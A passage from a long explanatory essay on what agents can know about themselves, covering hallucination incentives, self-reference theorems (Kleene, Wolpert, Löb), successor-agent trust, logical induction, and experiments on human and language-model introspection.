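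But the model can omit rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 percent, the error limit for 101 steps is about 1.5 percentage points, so an agent that treated the event as impossible could still meet the standard.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. It would make the same choice whether two actions worked 90 and 60 percent of the time or 30 and 20 percent.

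These theorems are good evidence that broad competence requires knowledge of the world. They don't show that the agent stores this knowledge in a separate part or can describe it. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, so the theorem does not address Hoffman's doubts about perception.

### When training rewards a guess

Language models perform many kinds of tasks, which should push them towards distinctions useful for many purposes. But training rewards particular outputs, and the output that earns the most reward is not always true.

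In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues traced many false statements to facts that follow no pattern. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling rules from many examples, but no pattern lets it work out a little-known person's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's analysis predicts that a model at this stage will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

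Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10 percent sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests should deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, the same guess loses 2.6 points on average, and guessing is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75 percent sure.

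A model may give a false answer even if it represents the world accurately. It may have a good estimate of its chance of being right and guess anyway because guessing is rewarded.

Other errors reflect which texts are common. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The method is the same for every message, so a system that applied it step by step would decode them all equally well. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

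McCoy and colleagues repeated these tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

### From familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones

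An agent's success on familiar tasks is good evidence that it will succeed on new ones that depend on the same distinctions and knowledge of what leads to what. A frog with all four percepts for salinity could learn, without any change to its senses, a third task such as avoiding a predator that lives only in very salty pools. The frog that can only tell middle levels from extremes could not, because very fresh and very salty pools look the same to it.

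The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* gives a similar example. An animal's perception suits its needs perfectly on Wednesday. On Thursday its needs change, and 75 units of a resource is now the right amount while 25 is far too little. The animal cannot tell the two amounts apart because it had no reason to distinguish them on Wednesday.

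An observer who measures only how well an animal performs can also miss such gaps. Dalla Riva simulated populations of animals in a world with 11 states, using six families of tasks. The animals had enough possible percepts to distinguish every state. In the family where every pair of states gave clearly different rewards, about 63 percent of the animals evolved to distinguish all 11. In four of the other families, almost none did. Yet the average error was low in all six, and if anything it was higher in the population where most animals distinguished all 11 states. An animal loses very little by confusing two states that give almost the same reward.

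The no-free-lunch theorems rule out any guarantee of good performance on every conceivable task, but unfamiliar tasks often have much in common with familiar ones. People cannot see magnetic fields, which their ancestors had no use for perceiving, but they can see which way a compass needle points, because telling directions apart was useful for many other things. An instrument can thus convert a difference that people did not evolve to perceive into one that they did. People still have to work out what the needle responds to, which they cannot do by sight alone.

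## What an agent can prove or predict about itself

An agent has difficulty studying itself because whatever does the studying is part of what it studies. Logicians, physicists and computer scientists have proved several limits on what such an agent can find out. But a program can get a complete description of itself, at least in one sense.

### A program that contains its own text

It may seem that nothing can contain a full description of itself. The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. The map would have to include a smaller map of itself, which would have to include a still smaller one, without end.

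A program can avoid this regress by using the same piece of text in two ways. An instruction in English can do it too:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will print all of it. The words in quotation marks supply both halves of the result, so they don't need to contain a smaller copy of themselves. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Cells also use one text in two ways, since they use their DNA sequence to make proteins and copy it when they divide.

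The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can do much more with its own text than print it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) states his recursion theorem in terms of numbered programs, where φₑ is whatever program number *e* computes. For any procedure *f* that always finishes and turns the number of one program into the number of another, there is some *e* for which φₑ = φ_f(e), so at least one program computes exactly the same thing as the program that *f* turns it into.

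Suppose *f* turns each program into a new one that counts the characters in the original. By the theorem, some program *e* counts the characters in its own code. The same argument works for any other computation, so a program can also search its code for mistakes or simulate itself on a given input.

A program's code may stay the same for years while its running state, which is everything in its memory at a given moment, changes millions of times a second. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, but if it uses 50 of those bits to record its whole state, the record can take only 2⁵⁰ forms and so cannot distinguish all the states. Adding memory does not help, because the added memory is part of the state too. The machine can still keep a partial record, or work out an earlier state from its code, its starting state and a log of its inputs.

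An agent can also have its own code without knowing what the code will do. Henry Rice proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way, such as answering 1 when its input is 0. Individual programs can still be easy to understand, and programmers write most programs to be understandable.

### The agent that does the opposite

If a predictor takes any program's text and always finishes with a forecast of whether that program will output 0 or 1, it will be wrong about at least one program. By Kleene's theorem, someone can write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and then outputs the other number. Moser and colleagues use the same construction to prove a limit on automatic tests of whether a change would improve a program.

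The program can make the prediction false only because it can run the predictor and react to the result. An outsider who keeps the forecast secret can simulate the program, including its use of the predictor, and write down what it will do.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made a related argument about people in 1960. Suppose a scientist knows everything about a woman's brain and calculates that she will order tea. Because her beliefs depend on the state of her brain, believing the forecast would change her brain, and the calculation would no longer describe it. The scientist could instead look for a forecast that would be true if she believed it. But this forecast might be false if she rejected it, in which case she would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that even if physical laws fully determine her brain's future state, there is no complete description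 of that state that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject.

This argument works for a complete description, which has to include whether she believes it, but not for every forecast. If she always orders tea, the forecast that she will order tea can be true whether or not she believes it.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot have complete and up-to-date information about its own state, because taking in the information changes the state. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he added that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If a mathematician could write out today the proof she will discover next year, she would already have discovered it. But she may be able to predict from her experience with similar problems that she will find a proof, or roughly how long it will take.

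A forecaster can also allow for the effect of the forecast. Suppose a man reads a forecast of his weekly spending, then spends $60 plus half the forecast amount. If the forecast is $120, he will spend $60 + $60, and the forecast will be correct. No such forecast exists for the program that does the opposite, because it has only two possible outputs and always gives the one that was not forecast.

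An agent can have a correct forecast of its own behavior if forecasts are allowed to involve chance. Meulemans and colleagues describe a machine that asks a reflective oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine never outputs 1 after a yes and always outputs 1 after a no. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle's definition permits either answer. So an agent can have correct beliefs about itself even when it is built to contradict them, although a correct forecast of 50 percent does little to predict what it will do next.

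### A question for Laplace's demon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proved that no such intellect inside the universe could be guaranteed to answer every question correctly.

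His proof applies to any "inference device", meaning anything that can be set up to consider a question and then answer yes or no. Let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe. Each history *u* determines the device's setup, *X*(*u*), and its answer, *Y*(*u*). The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, there is a setup with which it correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history where it has that setup. For example, a weather computer infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if it can answer both "Will it be cloudy?" and "Will it be clear?" correctly, whatever the weather.

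To infer its own answer, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct reply to "Will your answer be no?" If it replies yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no, and if it replies no, it is wrong because its answer is no. Every inference device therefore fails to infer at least one quantity.

The proof makes no assumption about the laws of physics, so it holds even in a finite, deterministic universe and for a device with unlimited computing power. Adding more devices doesn't let Laplace's demon escape these limits, because the demon and the added devices together count as one larger device. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) had already shown that observation, prediction and memory share this structure, and had traced the limits to the device being part of the universe it makes inferences about.

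Wolpert also proved a limit on pairs of devices. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice's answer will be yes, and asks Alice whether Bob's answer will be no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong. The theorem assumes that every setup of one device is compatible with every setup of the other, so that neither partly controls the other. Bob could still predict Alice perfectly, but then she could not predict him perfectly.

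Wolpert is more careful than some earlier writers, whose arguments he finds too informal. He rejects the claim that forecasters cannot account for the effect of someone learning their forecast, because engineers routinely design control systems that allow for such effects.

His own theorem is compatible with a great deal of self-knowledge. It proves that for each device there is some question the device cannot answer correctly, and the question used in the proof is about the very answer the device is giving. A machine that fails on this question could still predict every eclipse, every storm and the day its own battery will run out. Its failure also doesn't indicate poor reasoning, since neither of the available answers would have been right.

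### Adding a part that watches the rest

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that a system cannot gain a complete model of itself by adding a part that monitors its other parts.

They describe observation in terms of quantum reference frames, which are physical standards that give measurements a meaning, as a metre stick does for length. In a brain or computer, this would be whatever machinery turns incoming signals into a usable reading. Their main theorem is that a system cannot use such an instrument to determine how many elements the instrument has, or everything it does with its possible inputs. The system also cannot use it to determine these things about any of its other instruments.

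Part of the proof is a counting argument. Building an instrument that reads more than a few bits takes many more bits than it reads, so the instrument cannot take in enough information to count its own elements. A separate monitor could be bigger, but it would learn about the rest of the system only from the signals that reach it. Fields and colleagues compare this with Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of measurements from outside can determine everything a black box does. A box that has lit a lamp on each of 1,000 button presses may do something else on the next. The monitor also adds machinery, which would need another monitor.

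They conclude that a system's model of itself will always be incomplete, that extra layers of monitoring cannot complete it, and that the system cannot test it by observation. They also call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory", meaning that agents make up explanations of their own behaviour.

The theorem supports the claim about completeness much better than the claim about confabulation. Moore's result applies equally to an engineer who tests a pump, and nobody would say that the engineer's knowledge of pumps is made up. An incomplete model can also fail a test, even if no number of tests could prove it correct. For example, someone who wrongly believes they can hold their breath for five minutes can easily find out. A driver can also know when to refuel without a complete model of the car.

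Fields and colleagues accept that systems can model themselves and use those models to influence their own behaviour. Their theorem is also compatible with Kleene's. A program can hold a complete copy of its own code if its programmer put it there, but it could not establish by observation alone that the copy is complete or that the machine runs the code as written.

### What a formal system can prove about itself

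An agent that reasons by strict proof might hope to show that its methods never lead to falsehoods. Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Suppose *T* includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs. Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so *T* can express statements about its own proofs. Write Prov(*A*) for "*T* has a proof of *A*". *T* is consistent if it never proves a contradiction or a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, so we can write the statement that *T* is consistent, Con(*T*), as "not Prov(0 = 1)". The symbol ⊢ means "proves", ⊬ means "does not prove", and → means "if … then".

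- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:** if *T* is consistent, then *T* ⊬ Con(*T*). A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.
- **Löb's theorem:** if *T* ⊢ Prov(*A*) → *A*, then *T* ⊢ *A*. The system can prove "if I have a proof of *A*, then *A* is true" only when it can prove *A* itself.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents Gödel's theorem as the special case of Löb's in which *A* is the false statement 0 = 1. In that case, "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1.

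The proof of Löb's theorem, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out line by line, uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Suppose *T* proves that if *A* is provable, then *A* is true.
2. Let *L* be the sentence "If *L* is provable, then *A* is true." Gödel's coding allows *T* to express it.
3. If *T* proved *L*, it could check the proof and so prove that *L* is provable. Together with *L*, this would give a proof of *A*. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if *L* is provable, then *A* is provable.
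4. Combining steps 1 and 3, *T* proves that if *L* is provable, then *A* is true. But that is *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. *T* can check this proof too, so it proves that *L* is provable. From this and *L*, it proves *A*.

These theorems give no reason to suspect that arithmetic is inconsistent. Mathematicians can prove its consistency in a stronger system, such as standard set theory, but then they have to trust that system. Even a proof of *T*'s consistency inside *T* would be poor reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

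Löb's theorem helps some agents cooperate. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against programs whose code it can read. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise betrays. If FairBot plays a copy of itself and there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. *T* can therefore prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate", and by Löb's theorem *T* proves that both cooperate. Copies that search only for proofs up to a certain length also cooperate, as long as the limit is high enough.

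### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an agent that acts only on proof. Suppose the agent takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action will achieve its goal, and it is considering handing over to a successor that follows the same rule, also using *T*.

The agent can prove that if its successor takes an action *b*, then *T* proves "*b* achieves the goal". To approve the successor, it has to prove that *b* really will achieve the goal. The missing step is

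Prov("*b* achieves the goal") → *b* achieves the goal.

The agent needs this step for every action its successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, it can prove the step for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action achieves the goal. So it would have to check all its successor's plans in advance and could not delegate the search for plans it has not thought of. This holds even though both agents use the same system, and even if that system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

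The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system if *T* could prove that the weaker system was sound. But each successor would then have to choose a system weaker than its own for the next one. If an agent starts with a system three steps stronger than the weakest acceptable one, it can have at most three generations of successors.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes four related cases in which an agent may act only if it proves a certain statement.

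| What the agent has established | What it still cannot conclude |
|---|---|
| An assistant that uses the same system has proved *A* | *A* |
| It could prove *A* itself, but the proof would be too long to write out | *A* |
| For each number *n*, it could prove that *n* has a certain property | Every number has the property |
| Either *A* is true or it could prove *A* | *A* |

A designer can fix the cases of the assistant and the long proof by letting the agent act on "*A* is provable" as well as on *A*. This does not help with the other two cases.

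Weaver solves this by adding a weaker notion of trust. He calls a sentence assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The agent may infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. Weaver proved that a system with suitable rules for this notion can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The agent can act in all four cases if proving that *A* is assertible also allows it to do whatever *A* would permit.

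Acting on the weaker notion is safe if the original system is sound. Weaver proved that the extended system will then never prove a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible. The agent cannot prove that the original system is sound, so it has to trust the system from the start, much as people trust arithmetic.

A successor that acts independently is a harder case, because the first agent must approve all the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver lets the first agent act if it can prove that success is assertible to some degree, and holds its successor to a standard one degree stricter. With ordinary numbers, the stricter standards would eventually run out. He therefore uses a sequence of symbols, each standing for a number one greater than the next, without giving any of them a definite value. He calls this solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem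 has a standard one. A simpler option is to let the successor search for proofs and leave all the acting to the first agent.

### Dropping a premise

Ahrenbach looks for a way to block Löb's theorem. The theorem's proof relies on the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable. The corresponding rule for belief, called positive introspection, is that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Standard logics of belief combine this rule with the rule that agents never believe contradictions. Ahrenbach shows that these logics become inconsistent if the agent can also consider sentences that refer to themselves. The agent believes that its beliefs contain no contradiction, and by Löb's theorem it then believes a contradiction.

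Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In both, an agent can believe something without believing that it does, and can know something without knowing that it does. Dropping positive introspection takes little away from a model of human beings, who often don't notice what they believe.

Dropping the rule protects belief from Löb's theorem, but not knowledge from a paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Let *D* be the sentence "The agent knows that *D* is false." If *D* were true, the agent would know that it was false, and since an agent can know only what is true, *D* would be false. This proves that *D* is false, and in Ahrenbach's logics an agent knows everything that the logic proves. The agent therefore knows that *D* is false, which makes *D* true. The argument does not use positive introspection. To avoid it, Ahrenbach would have to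 restrict the sentences an agent can consider or weaken another of the rules for knowledge.

### Trust by degrees

Real agents rarely act only on proof. They give claims different degrees of confidence, including mathematical claims they have not had time to check. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about those mathematical claims. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this unrealistic requirement logical omniscience.

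In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed a theory of reasoning for agents that don't know every logical consequence of their beliefs. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out quickly could make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. They proved that a computer program can meet this standard. For example, if nobody can quickly predict digits far along in pi, the program will eventually price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents, because any lasting error would give traders a way to make money.

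A logical inductor can also have beliefs about its own beliefs. Consider the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents." At 40 cents the sentence would be true, so traders would profit by buying it, and at 60 cents it would be false, so they would profit by selling it. With one such sentence for each day, the price approaches 50 cents over time. This avoids a contradiction for much the same reason as the reflective oracle does.

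Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. Suppose a logical inductor now gives a conjecture a probability of 60 percent. If it assumes that it will later give the conjecture more than 90 percent, its probability under that assumption will already be at least about 90 percent, even if it doesn't know what it will discover in the meantime.

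This kind of self-trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because the reasoner never has to prove that its later conclusions are all true. It expects about 90 percent of the claims to which it later assigns 90 percent probability to be true. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge may be extremely long. Their program also wastes computing power and does not choose what to think about. An agent with a deadline could therefore trust itself in this way and still have very poor beliefs when it had to act.

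### When an agent would leave itself alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies an agent's trust in its later decisions rather than its later beliefs. Under the paper's definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to change how that later self will act, given the chance.

Many agents would want to change how they make decisions. Suppose a being that can predict people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, however, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides by what it knows at the time will refuse. That agent would therefore want to bind itself to pay before the toss.

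Demski and colleagues consider updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses all its responses at once and its success depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out its whole future behaviour, so it never has to trust a decision it cannot foresee.

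A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions without remembering the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it expects to earn an average of $4 by pressing red and $2 by pressing green. It may therefore press red both times, although it would have earned more by pressing green both times.

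To prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues need five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as being an agent that would give that response anyway |
| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes the response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications |
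| Action coordination | The agent is certain that it will not fall into traps like the one with the buttons |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by its present rule, though it need not know what it will choose |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values "whatever turns out to be best" at least as highly as the best option it could name |

Faith in joint argmax is the most demanding assumption about the agent's reasoning. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. It comes close to logical omniscience, since an agent with limited time often cannot tell how good its best option is until it finds it. The researchers think a realistic theorem would have to start from something like logical induction, but they have only conjectures about how to prove one.

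A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption slightly. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, it will not prefer any self-modification by more than ε. For the preference to disappear as the agent learns, this error has to shrink towards zero uniformly across all possible modifications.

Even in the original theorem, an agent that does not strictly prefer to change itself may be indifferent, and could then change itself for no reason. An agent's trust in itself can also be misplaced. Demski and colleagues measure each choice by the agent's own beliefs and goals, so an agent with a terrible prior could satisfy all five assumptions. The creatures in Yudkowsky's example, who expect darkness every morning, might not want to change anything about themselves.

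## How well people and language models observe their own reasoning

No agent can know everything about itself, but experiments can measure how much people and language models know about their own reasoning. This knowledge affects how well they can reason. Bhui and colleagues argue that good deliberation requires an accurate view of one's own abilities. For example, a student who overrates her memory will stop studying too early.

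Psychologists have compared people's explanations of their choices with independent evidence since the 1970s. With language models, researchers can also change a model's internal state directly and ask the model whether it detects a change.

### What a test must show

Introspection gives an agent access to its own states by a route that outsiders lack. An accurate self-description isn't enough to show introspection, because a language model that correctly describes itself as a neural network may only be repeating what it learned from its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore also requires the report to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

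Even then, the agent may have learned about its state as an outside observer would. Someone who concludes that he is nervous because he sees his hands shaking has no advantage over anyone else who can see them. Experimenters can test for this by giving an outside observer the same behavioural evidence and checking whether the observer judges the agent's state as accurately as the agent does.

Lindsey also requires that a model register an internal state before reporting it, which is harder to test. Suppose an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because of the push, without first registering the state. Lindsey would not count this as introspection. He acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement.

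### Reasons that people get wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

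In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across several such pairs, the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The students usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same everyday theories an outsider would use. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having students judge a job applicant from a file whose details varied. The students' accounts of which details had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. For most of the judgements, neither the accounts nor the guesses matched the real influences.

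These experiments measured influence by comparing groups, which makes it harder for participants to judge what influenced their own choices. A shopper who took the right-hand pair could not know whether she would have taken the same pair if it had been at the other end of the table. A quarter of shoppers would have chosen that pair even if position had no effect, so some of those who denied being influenced by position may have been right. But anyone who said that her pair was better made was mistaken, because the pairs were identical.

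Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, because they knew what each person had chosen. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In 3 of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed at the time in only about 13 percent of these rounds. Some then explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

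In choice blindness experiments, people choose between two faces, are secretly handed the one they rejected, and can still fluently explain why they chose it. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of why someone made a choice. But the experiments don't show that people also invent explanations for choices they did make. Someone might have had a real reason for preferring the first face and lost track of it when shown the other.

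People also have trouble seeing their own biases, even after learning what to look for. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross had students compare themselves with their peers on various personal qualities. Most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that people commonly do this and asked whether it had affected their ratings. Of those who had rated themselves better than average, 63 percent said their ratings were objective and 13 percent said they were too modest. Some of these students may really have been better than average, but probably not so many.

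Pronin has since argued that people look inward for signs of bias and, finding none, conclude that they are unbiased. This method fails if a bias leaves no trace that the person can notice, as apparently happened with the position of the stockings.

### Reasons that people get right

More recent experiments give a better picture of human introspection, at least for choices people make by comparing listed features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine features of each option, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, people reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

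The researchers worked out the weights that best explained each person's choices. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and each home is scored from 0 to 1 on both. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth about 0.70 to this person, and one that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth about 0.58, so the person should choose the first. Researchers can learn a good deal about a person's weights from a hundred such choices.

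The weights people reported matched the fitted weights well, with an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell exactly together. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which made their weights easy to report accurately. But leaving these people out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

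People were less accurate about the method they had used. There were six possible methods, including weighing every feature, relying on one feature, and counting the features on which one option was better. Between 35 and 47 percent of people named the method that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also ran the outsider test. They showed each of several hundred observers one person's choices and paid them for accurately estimating that person's weights. The average correlation was about 0.63 for observers of home choices and 0.32 for observers of film choices, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. The people who made the choices were not paid for accuracy, so lack of motivation does not explain the observers' lower scores.

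The people choosing might still have relied on something other than introspection, such as a belief that they are the sort of person who hates small homes. The researchers found no signs of this when they looked. People with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers did no better when their background was similar to the chooser's. These results make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

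The results surprised specialists. Before seeing them, 147 decision researchers predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the home choices, and senior faculty predicted 0.32.

### Why the human results differ

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found much weaker self-knowledge with a similar method. People made 14 choices among three imaginary high schools, described by features such as graduation rate and average test score. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The two sets of weights predicted different schools in 16 to 21 percent of decisions.

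Some of this gap comes from measurement. In the first study, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who knew their weights perfectly. These simulated people averaged only 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real participants.

| | Stockings | Schools | Homes and films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that people had to report | Position in a row | Seven listed features | Nine listed features |
| Choices per person | 1 | 14 | 100 |
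| How researchers found the influence | Compared positions across shoppers | Fitted weights to each person's choices | Fitted weights and a method to each person's choices |
| Result | Virtually everyone denied the influence | Average correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 | Average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 |

The last two columns are not directly comparable because the researchers calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues asked whether each person knew which features mattered most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer took one feature at a time and asked whether the people who gave it more weight also reported giving it more. Someone who reports only what most people care about could do fairly well on the first measure but would have no advantage on the second. The comparison with observers is therefore better evidence of introspection than the high correlations are. Cash and Oppenheimer's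 participants may also have known more about their choices than an outsider would, but the study had no observers to compare them with.

Several conditions probably helped the people choosing homes and films. They could see the features as they chose and were deliberately comparing them, whereas the shoppers were not considering position. Morris and colleagues also told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. They also allowed for people choosing in different ways. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighed all the features, but only 40 percent of people in the new studies did, so those researchers may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

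These experiments did not vary the conditions one at a time, so they cannot show how much each one matters. Morris and colleagues suggest adding a subtle visual cue that changes how people choose and asking them to report the change. If people could do this, it would be strong evidence of introspection, because they could not infer the cue's effect from any everyday theory.

Individuals' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People's questionnaire answers about how well they understood themselves did not predict their accuracy.

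### Adding a thought to a network

Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put something like a specified thought into language models and asked whether they noticed, which no experimenter can do with a human brain. The company announced the work in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025).

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a concept, a researcher records the activations while the model reads text involving the concept, then subtracts the activations recorded for a comparison text. Adding this pattern to the model's activations later pushes the model towards the concept without changing the text it reads. Lindsey calls this concept injection.

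He told Anthropic's Claude models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. In one case he injected an activation pattern taken from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about shouting, so it could not have worked this out by reading its own answer.

Even when Lindsey injected a concept into a model at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models he tested, detected and named it in only about 20 percent of trials. He says that the models still usually fail, and that their further remarks, such as how intense the thought seemed, may be invented.

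Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations, though the injection easily fooled this check. The people with the swapped photographs mostly failed to make a similar check against their earlier choices.

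### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 31.7 percent. These figures exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model with a false-alarm rate of 9 percent would still have about a 6 percent chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials.

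The models were much worse at naming the concept. Llama named it in at most 12.9 percent of injections and Qwen in at most 13.9 percent. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that even the correct names came from the injection's effect on the model's speech. A model with the pattern for bread added to it tends to talk about bread anyway, so it may say "bread" without having recognised the thought. Three further results fit this explanation:

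- When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it detected about as many injections as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
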